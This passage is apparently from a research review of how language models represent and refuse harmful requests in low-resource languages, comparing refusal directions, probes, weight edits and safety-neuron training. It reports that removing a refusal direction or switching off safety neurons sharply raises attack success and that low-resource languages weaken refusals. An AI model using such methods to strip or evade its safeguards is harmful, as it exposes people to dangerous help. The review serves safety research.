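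Belarusian may differ from the others partly because it is closely related to Russian, and not only because of its resource level. It shares many words with Russian, so the model could handle some Belarusian text using what it learned from Russian. Tajik is similarly close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic, so its tokens hardly overlap with those of Persian text. Testing both languages in a second script would help separate the effect of relatedness from that of spelling.

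Translation quality also limits the results. Ivanova, who does not have native proficiency in any of the three added languages, relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. If a translation makes a harmful request unclear, the model's hidden state for that request may move closer to those for harmless requests, even if the model understands the language well.

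The two studies reached different results for Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that its refusal direction was roughly parallel to those of the other languages in three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Ivanova found that it diverged in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Yoruba's silhouette score fell from 0.288 in the smaller model to 0.085 in the larger one, while the English score hardly changed. Model size, the chosen layer and the filtered requests could all contribute to the difference. Running both models on the same unfiltered requests and comparing every layer would help narrow down the cause.

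### More evidence from low-resource languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found still less agreement with English. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions into four African languages. The researchers compared each language's difference of averages with the English one at layer 16, and the table gives the cosines.

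| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

Swahili in Llama is the only clear exception, and in Mistral Swahili has a negative cosine. A language's resource level is therefore not enough to predict whether its refusal direction will match the English one in a given model.

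Oppong and colleagues calculated how much of the English shift each language retains by multiplying the cosine by the ratio of the two shifts' lengths. Swahili in Llama retained 27 per cent, and every other combination in the table retained less than 9 per cent. Dividing these percentages by the cosines shows that the shifts were about 0.3 to 0.6 times as long as the English one. Most of the loss therefore came from the shifts differing in direction from the English one, whereas in the earlier Hindi example it came entirely from the shift being shorter.

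This study averaged over all the harmful prompts, including those a model would answer, while Wang and colleagues kept only those it was likely to refuse. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Hausa, only the English shift includes preparation for a refusal. The low cosines may therefore reflect differences in whether the model refuses, as well as in how it represents harm.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) also reports a conflicting result. A single direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in Amharic, Swahili and four other low-resource languages. If the Amharic shift were perpendicular to that direction, harmful and harmless Amharic requests would have the same average position along it, and the direction could hardly separate them. Aziz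 and colleagues used different requests and mostly earlier layers (layer 10 in Llama and 15 in Qwen), so both results could be correct in their own settings. Testing both sets of requests at every layer would show whether the depth or the data caused the difference.

### One average, several components

A single direction may combine several kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed 11 directions in the tuned Gemma-2-9B from different categories of request. They fell most naturally into two groups, one of which contained safety refusals. Two languages could therefore have different average directions because the model refuses for different reasons in each language, even if it represents harm the same way in both.

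In Yoruba, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones may remove part of the refusal signal, because the harmless average would include many refusals. According to Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 39.8 per cent of harmless Yoruba requests, compared with 0.4 per cent of harmless English ones. The model may often refuse because it doesn't understand the request. Computing the direction from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones would avoid this problem.

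The results are also less uniform across languages when the hidden states are broken into smaller components. *When Safety Speaks a Language* used sparse autoencoders to find the five features in each language that best predicted whether a model's answer would be harmful or safe. Languages shared these features most in the middle layers, and English was the most isolated of the eight languages. In one example, the average cosine similarity between each English feature and its closest Hindi counterpart was only 0.021, about what unrelated directions would give.

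This result does not directly contradict parallel refusal directions. The average of many features can point the same way in two languages even if the five most predictive features differ. The features also distinguish unsafe from safe answers to potentially harmful questions, whereas a refusal direction compares harmful requests with harmless ones. But the result makes it risky to infer from a high cosine similarity that two languages use the same internal components. The paper concludes that the degree of sharing depends on the model's architecture.

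### The arrangement after tuning

Both Wang et al. and Ivanova studied only tuned models. Their results describe how refusal directions are arranged after tuning, but cannot show whether tuning made them parallel, rotated directions that were already parallel, or affected some languages less than others.

English experiments suggest that this gap matters, because training changes the refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT version and the Instruct version. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned versions, while a direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed. The base model refused only 21 per cent of the harmful prompts in the test, so its refusal direction, calculated as a difference of averages, may mainly reflect topic and have little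 to do with refusal.

The training method also affects the new direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned three base models with ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. Ordinary SFT and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from training on reasoning. Two chat models could therefore differ in how well their refusal directions match across languages partly because their developers used different methods. However, neither this experiment nor the comparison of Llama versions included a second language.

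The parallel directions in tuned models could have arisen in two ways. Pretraining may already have given harmful requests a similar shift in every language, which English tuning then turned towards refusal in all of them at once. Or the shifts may have pointed in different directions until tuning added the same component to each. To tell which happened, researchers could run PolyRefuse through the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model and compare the directions at each stage. If the direction changes between the base and tuned models in the same way in Thai as in English, but much less in Tajik, then the effect of English training transferred to Thai but largely not to Tajik.

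## Are harmful requests recognised in low-resource languages?

Tuned models refuse harmful requests much less often in low-resource languages, and researchers disagree about why. When a model answers an Amharic request for a way to poison a well, it may have failed to represent the request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm without acting on it. The first problem requires more training in Amharic, while the second may require only a lower threshold for refusal. Studies published between June and September 2026 support each side. Together, they suggest that models do represent something about dangerous requests in many low-resource languages, but that the signal is weaker than in English and may reflect a request's topic more than its intent.

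### Requests that score as harmful but get no refusal

Aziz and colleagues argue that models recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages but fail to act on that recognition. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each had more than 1 per cent. The six low-resource languages, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, each had less than 0.1 per cent. The other seven, including Hindi, were in between. Three tuned models replied to 572 harmful requests in each language, and GPT-4o-mini judged which replies were refusals.

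| Harmful requests refused | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% |
| Low-resource average | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Hindi | 66.3% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |

Across the three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9 per cent in high-resource languages and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. In Amharic, Qwen refused 5.4 per cent of harmless requests and a slightly smaller share of harmful ones, so its few refusals there had no apparent connection with whether a request was harmful.

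The overall gap does not depend on the choice of judge. Using Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge changed the average for four of the low-resource languages by less than four percentage points in each model. Figures for individual languages are less reliable. For Llama in Korean, a third judge gave a refusal rate 45 percentage points higher than GPT-4o-mini did.

Aziz and colleagues looked for a harm signal inside the models by computing a single difference of averages from the ten high-resource languages combined, at the last token of the prompt. They picked the layer where removing this direction reduced refusals most. With that choice, removing the direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 per cent in the other two models. A request's harm score, $s(x)$, is the inner product of its hidden state with this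 direction.

They then tested whether the scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages, using a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|H|\,|N|}\sum_{x\in H}\sum_{y\in N}\Big(\mathbf 1[s(x)>s(y)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s(x)=s(y)]\Big)$$

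Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests and $N$ the set of harmless ones. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Most languages had an AUROC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. Several languages had a high AUROC but a low refusal rate, so Aziz and colleagues conclude that many of the failures cannot be explained by a complete absence of harm information.

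### Shifted scores and compressed scores

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while no request scores high enough to trigger a refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the harm score exceeds 5:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUROC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Swahili, shifted | 3, 4, 5 | −2, −1, 0 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
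| Swahili, compressed | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.94 | 0 of 3 |

In the shifted case, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless Swahili as clearly as it does in English, and a lower threshold would fix the problem. In the compressed case, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages has shrunk from 5 to 2, so the representation is weaker. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages in all three models. They don't report how far the harmless scores moved, so their results could reflect either a shift or a compression.

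An AUROC of 0.85 already implies some weakening. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, and their means were $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC would be $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.99 then corresponds to a gap of 3.3 standard deviations, and 0.85 to a gap of 1.5. The AUROC is also insensitive near its maximum, since halving the gap from 6 to 3 standard deviations lowers it only from 1.00 to 0.98.

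As with the refusal directions, the low scores may also partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse or answer, rather than a failure to recognise harm. Comparing the scores of refused and answered harmful requests in English would show how large this effect is.

Aziz and colleagues also added the direction to the models' hidden states. Refusals in low-resource languages rose, though this took a larger addition than in high-resource languages. This shows that the later layers can still produce a refusal when the input is strong enough. It is weaker evidence that the models had recognised the harm, since Aziz and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues had earlier made models refuse harmless requests in the same way.

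A further test supports a failure to act, at least in Qwen. The researchers trained a classifier on hidden states from high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and added the direction whenever the classifier flagged a request as harmful. Some harmful requests still got no refusal. The classifier had correctly flagged 68 per cent of these in Qwen, 50 per cent in Llama and 6 per cent in Gemma. For Qwen in Amharic, more than half of all harmful requests were flagged but still not refused. A better threshold would not help with such requests, whereas most of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed.

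### When the harmless requests look dangerous

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless requests in this experiment were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. The harmless requests came from Alpaca and have little in common with requests for weapons or malware, so a probe (a simple classifier that reads hidden states) could separate the two groups by topic.

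An example with two coordinates shows how. The first coordinate stands for a dangerous topic and the second for harmful intent. The imaginary model represents both in English, but only the topic in Amharic:

| Request | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: "How can I poison a well?" | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Easy negative: "Suggest three healthy breakfasts." | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| Hard negative: "How can I tell if a well is poisoned?" | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |

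Subtracting the English easy negative from the English harmful request gives the direction (4, 2). The three English requests score 10, −10 and 6 along this direction, and the three Amharic ones score 8, −8 and 8. With many requests of each kind, the easy test would give an AUROC of 1 in both languages. With hard negatives, the English AUROC would still be 1, but the Amharic one would be 0.5, because the model represents the poisoner's request and the worried villager's request the same way in Amharic. A probe trained on the English hard negatives would use the direction (0, 2) and also have an AUROC of 0.5 in Amharic.

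Balani and Panda ran both tests on two tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The easy test compared harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of explicit malicious instructions, with Alpaca instructions. The hard test used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts closely resemble each other. Length alone separated the easy sets with an AUROC of 0.69 and the hard sets with 0.53. Balani and Panda trained each probe only on English hidden states, then applied it to translations into nine languages.

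| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, AUROC fell by less than 0.04 between the easy and the hard test for the high-resource languages, but by 0.20 to 0.42 for Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. By the same conversion as before, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a gap of 1.1 standard deviations, and 0.56 to a gap of 0.2. The signal is therefore weak but present in Telugu and Swahili, and close to chance in Amharic.

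This could also explain the refusal gap. A well-tuned model should not refuse every question that mentions poison, so its refusals need to depend on intent. If Qwen represents the dangerous topic of an Amharic request but not the intent, it could still produce a high AUROC against Alpaca instructions while lacking the information it needs to refuse. The gap would then come from a failure to represent intent rather than a failure to act on recognised harm. Balani and Panda did not measure refusals, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the languages with the lowest hard-negative scores should also be those where a model refuses dangerous and innocent questions on the same topic at similar rates.

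### More than the negatives changed

The two tests differ in more than their harmless requests, which weakens the conclusion that hard negatives alone caused the fall. The harmful requests changed from AdvBench to XSTest, and the probe's training data changed too. Balani and Panda also chose the layer with the best English score separately for each test, which moved the probe from layer 13 to layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Languages separate again in the late layers, so an English probe might transfer badly at layer 23 even if the model distinguishes harmful from harmless Amharic well at layer 17. In Aya, the probe moved from layer 3 to layer 20 of 32, which is further from the output than in Qwen, but the losses were nearly as large. Depth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, but AUROC values for every layer in every language would show how much it explains.

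The retrained probe may also have learned something specific to English. Balani and Panda cite experiments by Schwarz in which a probe based on a difference of averages scored above 0.99 on harmful and harmless prompts from separate sources, but only 0.59 to 0.69 on prompts matched for topic and form. Balani and Panda's own English probe reached 0.997 on XSTest, but it had trained on other XSTest prompts and could have learned phrasing that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in English and disappears in translation. A cleaner test would keep Aziz and colleagues' direction fixed and replace only the harmless requests, in both English and Amharic.

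Balani and Panda also misdescribe their data, calling the 200 harmful XSTest prompts "safe requests" written to resemble unsafe ones. They probably still labelled the prompts correctly, because the sizes of their two groups match XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts.

Even with these reservations, the hard test shows that the easy one cannot establish that the representation is intact. Aziz and colleagues' results on other benchmarks have the same limitation. Their best Gemma classifier scored 0.933 on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests translated by native speakers. This score is balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests. MultiJail has no harmless requests, so they again used Alpaca instructions for comparison.

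### Literal and localised requests

Another weakness of translated benchmarks is that they cover only harms that English speakers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. An English benchmark is unlikely to include questions about those products. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) argues that safety training in other languages helps least with culture-specific harms, because recognising them depends on the model's knowledge.

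Oppong and colleagues also tested localised versions of their harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers rewrote the literal translations the way people in their communities would ask the questions. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, for instance, *akaunti bandia* became *akaunti feki*, where *feki* is a colloquial borrowing of the English "fake".

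Localisation made little difference to how the models' hidden states shifted from safe to harmful text. The cosine between this shift and the English refusal direction was already near zero for most of the literal versions. Localisation lowered it in 10 of the 12 combinations of language and model, but by only 0.02 on average across all 12. The largest fall was for Hausa in Qwen2.5, from 0.03 to −0.07, while Swahili in Llama barely changed, from 0.463 to 0.458. Most of the loss of similarity to the English refusal direction therefore comes with the change of language, not the local wording.

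But this is weak evidence about culturally specific harms, because many rewrites changed the wording and kept the harm. The literal and localised shifts are also very similar, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996, partly because both start from the same average for safe text. If that average lies far from both sets of harmful questions, the two shifts will be nearly parallel whatever the questions are about.

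The choice of safe text also affects the comparison with English. The safe English examples came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a corpus of translated sentences, and the others from collections of instructions in each language. Each shift therefore reflects a difference in source as well as in harmfulness. If the harm component were identical in English and Twi, with length 1, and each language's difference in source added an unrelated component of length 2, the cosine between the two shifts would be only $1/(1+4)=0.2$. Using translations of the same safe prompts in every language would remove this problem.

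Aziz and colleagues' method did better on locally written harmful requests. They tested it on IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that covers topics such as regional separatism and supernatural claims. Without intervention, the models refused 6 to 16 per cent of the benchmark's harmful requests. The classifier missed only about 5 per cent, and no more than 3.3 per cent of those about regional sensitivities. Low miss rates alone are weak evidence that it recognises harm, because a classifier that flags anything unlike an Alpaca instruction would also miss few harmful requests. The method performed worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, which Aziz and colleagues describe as less directly worded than requests about weapons. This pattern would be expected if the classifier relied partly on dangerous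 vocabulary.

### Understanding the request at all

The model may not understand the language, a simpler possibility that the argument over representation and action leaves out. Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 answered a Twi question in French and said the question seemed to be in Wolof. In Amharic, it produced corrupted script and sometimes replied in Chinese. A model that understands a language this poorly cannot be expected to recognise harm in it, and a better refusal threshold would help little.

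Garbled replies also affect the refusal rates, because Aziz and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to count them as non-refusals. Some of Qwen's failures to refuse in Amharic may therefore have been nonsense rather than useful help with a harmful request.

Oppong and colleagues read one of Mistral's Swahili replies as clear evidence of a failure to act. Asked to find a buyer for stolen goods, the model offered in Swahili to do so, and they write that it understood both the language and the intent. However, in a note on the same example, they say the model had only a limited understanding of the question, and one reply could not settle the issue in any case.

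Their wider measure of behaviour is hard to interpret. They calculated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusal phrases, such as *Samahani* ("Sorry") in Swahili. This probability averaged 1.05 per cent for literal questions and 1.15 per cent for localised ones. The measure misses refusals that are worded differently, such as Llama's refusal to open the fake account, which began *Sina uwezo* ("I am unable"). Hausa had the highest probability of the four languages, at almost 4 per cent, although its shift was among the least similar to the English one. The phrase probabilities therefore do not support the idea that closeness to the English direction determines refusal.

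### Could poor translation explain the gap?

A model can't be expected to refuse a prompt that lost its harmful meaning in translation. Both sides of the dispute checked for this by translating their prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals.

Measured translation quality does not explain the refusal gap for Aziz and colleagues' explicit requests. The harmful Sinhala requests scored 94.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning and the Chinese ones 93.6, but Qwen refused 41 per cent of the Sinhala requests and 81 per cent of the Chinese ones. Amharic and Korean also had nearly equal scores, 92.1 and 92.7, but Qwen refused 4 per cent of the Amharic requests and 77 per cent of the Korean ones.

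The scores may not be fully reliable. Wang and colleagues gave the harmful Yoruba requests 72, but Aziz and colleagues later gave the same translations 91.8, so the score evidently depends on the translator or the similarity model. A translator may also correct its own odd phrasing when translating back into English, which would make a bad translation look good.

Balani and Panda checked their translations by translating them back into English and scoring the results with chrF, a character-based measure. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same scores, between 67.6 and 68.6, but in Qwen their AUROC fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively. Across all nine languages, resource level still predicted the fall after they controlled for chrF (a partial correlation of 0.70). That control is less convincing for hard negatives than for explicit requests. If a question about how to "kill"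 a frozen computer program were translated with a verb for murder, it would become nonsense or a threat, but the verb would still come back into English as "kill" and leave the chrF score unchanged. Such errors are more likely because Balani and Panda used a small translation model with 600 million parameters. Poor translation could therefore explain part of the fall, and native speakers would need to check the prompts to show how much.

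The tokenizer is another possible cause. Qwen's tokenizer splits the Telugu prompts into about eight tokens for each English word, compared with about one for Mandarin. When Balani and Panda also controlled for token count, resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, but neither did token count. Hindi is a counterexample to a simple tokenizer explanation, because it lost only 0.07 despite having slightly more tokens per word than Amharic in Qwen (5.3 against 5.2). Nine languages are too few to separate the two effects.

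### Where the signal appears, and how it mixes with language

*When Safety Speaks a Language* shows why the choice of layer matters in this dispute. It used questions about technology, many of them ethically ambiguous. The table lists the layers, counting from 0, where the five features that best predicted each kind of answer were most informative.

| Model | Layers | Harmful-answer features | Safe-answer features | Harmful-answer features peak first |
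|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19–31 | 14–31 | 5 of 8 languages |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 21–26 | 21–27 | 6 of 8 languages |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 28–40 | 33–38 | 3 of 8 languages |

Aziz and colleagues, by contrast, changed refusals most by intervening at layers 10, 15 and 20 in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The results are compatible because removing a direction in the middle of the network can prevent a refusal that only becomes fully predictable near the output. The late features predict the model's answer, but they cannot show whether the model recognised the request as harmful, because it can give a harmful answer whether or not it recognised the harm.

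The study also measured the overlap between the harm features and features that identify the language. For each harm feature, it took the highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features, then averaged these values. Unrelated directions would give about 0.02. In the late layers, the average was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, and it reached 0.57 for Hindi in Qwen. In six of Gemma's eight languages, it was 0.08 to 0.13.

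Such mixing could shift harm scores. If Hindi lies 6 units from English and the harm direction has a cosine of −0.3 with that difference, every Hindi request scores 1.8 units lower, whether or not it is harmful. Fewer Hindi requests then reach the threshold, although their ranking stays the same. But Aziz and colleagues also found lower scores for harmful requests in Gemma, where the overlap is small, so mixing cannot fully explain the lower scores.

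Interventions confirm that the overlap affects the models' answers. Switching off the harm features for Hindi reduced harmful answers from 27 to 8 per cent in Llama, from 51 to 20 per cent in Qwen and from 11 to 8 per cent in Gemma. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their output in Hindi afterwards, but Gemma did not. The judges counted incoherent answers as safe, and about a fifth to a quarter of the answers from Llama and Qwen were no longer fully fluent, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from damage to the models' output.

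Replacing Vietnamese harm features in Qwen with Chinese ones had a larger effect, cutting the share of output lines in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points. Choosing features nearly perpendicular to the language features reduced this loss to about 1 point, but harmful answers also fell less. So at least in Qwen, the strongest harm features are not cleanly separable from the language.

None of the eight languages is in the other studies' low-resource group, so applying this account to Amharic or Twi is a guess. The account is still a reason to be careful with Balani and Panda's Qwen result, because layer 23 is in the part of the network where harm and language features overlap most.

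### Where the studies disagree

Balani and Panda agree with Aziz and colleagues about the results on easy negatives but disagree about what they mean, because the two studies use "represent" differently. A model may carry information that separates dangerous topics from everyday ones, information about intent, or a signal strong enough to cause a refusal. Aziz and colleagues established the first of these in most languages they tested. Balani and Panda's results make it doubtful that information about intent survives in the same form. Neither study justifies choosing representation or action as the single cause, and a signal too weak to reach the refusal threshold could be described as a failure of either.

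The conflict with Oppong and colleagues is more direct, because both studies examined the same tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic and Swahili. A small positive cosine is compatible with a high AUROC. If a language's shift is 20 times the standard deviation of scores along the high-resource direction, a cosine of 0.1 still puts harmful and harmless requests 2 standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of 0.92. A negative cosine would conflict with a high AUROC, because harmful requests would then score lower than harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues found negative values for Amharic in both models and for Swahili in Qwen. Possible causes include their unmatched safe texts, the layer, and the use of English alone instead of ten pooled languages.

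*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of paired harmful and harmless prompts in 18 languages, also found that the directions representing harmfulness in its lowest-resource group of languages were close to perpendicular to the English ones. This makes unmatched data a less likely explanation for the low cosines.

All these probes and cosines are based on English or other high-resource languages, so a low score may mean only that the model represents harm in a different direction in the low-resource language. Training a probe on Amharic hard negatives and testing it on other Amharic prompts would test this. If the probe succeeded where the English one had failed, the model would be representing harmful intent, but in a form that English safety training had not connected to refusal. If it also failed, on prompts that native speakers had written and checked, the model would much more likely be failing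 to represent harmful intent.

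## Bringing languages together on purpose, and what it costs

If a model answers a harmful Bengali request because its hidden state is too close to those of harmless requests, moving that hidden state should make the model refuse. Experiments that do this can test whether the position of hidden states causes the behaviour, which correlations alone cannot show. But the training that moves hidden states also exposes the model to extra text, often including refusals in the test languages, and that text could change behaviour by itself. The best evidence therefore comes from comparisons with a model trained on the same text without the objective that moves hidden states.

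### Widening the gap between harmful and harmless

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, directly targets the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in a model's representations. It reports that harmful prompts lie closer to the region of harmless prompts in low-resource languages than in English. This shortfall in separation correlated strongly with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

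The paper's training method, SMO, uses each request's shortfall from the English standard as its training signal. If an English request lies 6 units from the harmless region and its Swahili translation lies only 2 units from it, the shortfall is 4. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut attack success in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to zero, while general multilingual performance stayed strong.

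That result is consistent with weak separation causing the unsafe answers. But a model that refused every question mentioning poison would also have an attack success rate of zero. Tests of maths or general knowledge would not reveal this over-refusal, but hard negatives in the same languages would. Comparing SMO with ordinary safety tuning on the same requests would also show how much of the gain comes from the separation signal.

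### Editing weights without training

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) used a single calculation to move the representations of harmful requests towards English. They identified "safety neurons", feed-forward neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. High-resource languages shared many of these neurons, but low-resource languages shared fewer. Liang and colleagues then changed the weights leading into the neurons so that harmful requests in a low-resource language would activate them as the English versions do.

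The change $\Delta W$ minimises

$$\lVert X_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W-D\rVert_F^2+\gamma\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $X_{\text{harm}}$ and $X_{\text{safe}}$ are the layer's inputs for harmful and harmless requests, and $D$ is the difference between the English activations and the current ones. The first term reduces that difference, the second discourages any effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. A further constraint limits $\Delta W$ to a few directions.

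The second term can protect harmless requests only if the model already represents them differently from harmful ones. If a harmful and a harmless request have perpendicular inputs, the edit can fully correct the harmful one without affecting the harmless one. If their inputs are identical and $\lambda$ is negligible, both activations shift by $D/(1+\gamma)$, which is half the full correction when $\gamma=1$. A villager's question about whether a well is poisoned would then be pushed towards refusal as much as a question about how to poison it. Liang and colleagues used ordinary reasoning questions as their harmless examples and did not test for unnecessary refusals.

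The tests covered seven models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. For five of the models, the table gives the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts before and after the edit, followed by average accuracy on MGSM and a multilingual general-knowledge test.

| Model | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 | 18.6% → 18.4% | 26.5% → 27.2% |
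| Llama-3.2-3B | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 | 32.8% → 32.8% | 37.1% → 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 → 14 | 182 → 152 | 118 → 81 | 27.5% → 25.1% | 41.6% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 | 31.0% → 30.9% | 47.2% → 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 | 32.0% → 31.6% | 49.4% → 49.2% |

The edit helped in most cases, but Bengali, which needed it most, improved proportionally less than Japanese in every model. Hebrew did not improve in either Llama model. Most losses in ability were under a point, though two models lost more than two points on one of the tests. Without the examples used to protect harmless text, which Liang and colleagues call utility anchors, maths accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B fell to 11.0 per cent.

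Liang and colleagues call the test "zero-shot" because the calculation used none of its prompts. But it did use other harmful requests in the same eight languages, so the results don't show transfer to new languages. Liang and colleagues also reduced harmful answers in several languages by amplifying only the English safety neurons. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these neurons affect refusal than that a request has to resemble its English version for the model to refuse it.

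### Safety neurons that languages share

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, included the kind of control such experiments need. Their "neurons" are single rows or columns of the matrices in the attention layers. They measured how much switching off each neuron changed the model's output. A neuron counted as a safety neuron if it was among the most influential 3 per cent for jailbreak prompts (written to get past a model's safeguards) but not for ordinary ones.

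Zhang and colleagues switched off each language's safety neurons, which raised average attack success on translated harmful instructions from 15.6 to 41.5 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 30.2 to 67.0 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed it by less than 1.5 percentage points. When they switched off only the safety neurons that each language shared with English, attack success outside English rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent in Qwen and from 34.3 to 40.7 per cent in Llama. These rises support a shared mechanism, but they are much smaller than those from switching off all of a language's safety neurons, and they do not justify the claim that other languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English.

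To strengthen the shared mechanism, Zhang and colleagues trained only the English safety neurons, which make up about 0.5% of the parameters. They used 802 jailbreak prompts with safe refusals, in English and in translation. The table shows average attack success on MultiJail.

| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| English safety neurons | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |
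| Equal number of random neurons | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| English data only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| All parameters | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% |

The random-neuron models were trained on the same text, so the difference between the second and third rows comes from the choice of neurons. In Qwen, that choice accounts for almost all of the improvement. In Llama, training random neurons achieved nearly two-thirds of the reduction, so much of the gain came from the translated refusals. English data alone more than doubled attack success in Gemma but cut it by about two-thirds in Llama.

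The benefit also extended to languages left out of training. When Zhang and colleagues omitted Bengali from Llama's training data, attack success in Bengali still fell from roughly 70 per cent to 13–15 per cent on two benchmarks. The paper's tables swap the two Bengali starting values and give identical scores for Gemma and Llama after LoRA training. The comparisons with rival methods therefore need checking, but these errors don't affect the random-neuron control.

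Both models largely kept their general ability. Maths accuracy rose from 54.7 to 55.5 per cent in Gemma and from 55.1 to 56.4 per cent in Qwen, while general-knowledge scores changed by less than a point in both. Training all of Gemma's parameters, however, reduced its maths accuracy to 23.9 per cent and its general-knowledge score to 12.9 per cent. That general-knowledge score is below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

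After training, more of Llama's safety neurons were shared with English. But the model had also learned from refusals in each language, so this increase could be a result of safer behaviour as well as its cause.

### Training behaviour and leaving the geometry free

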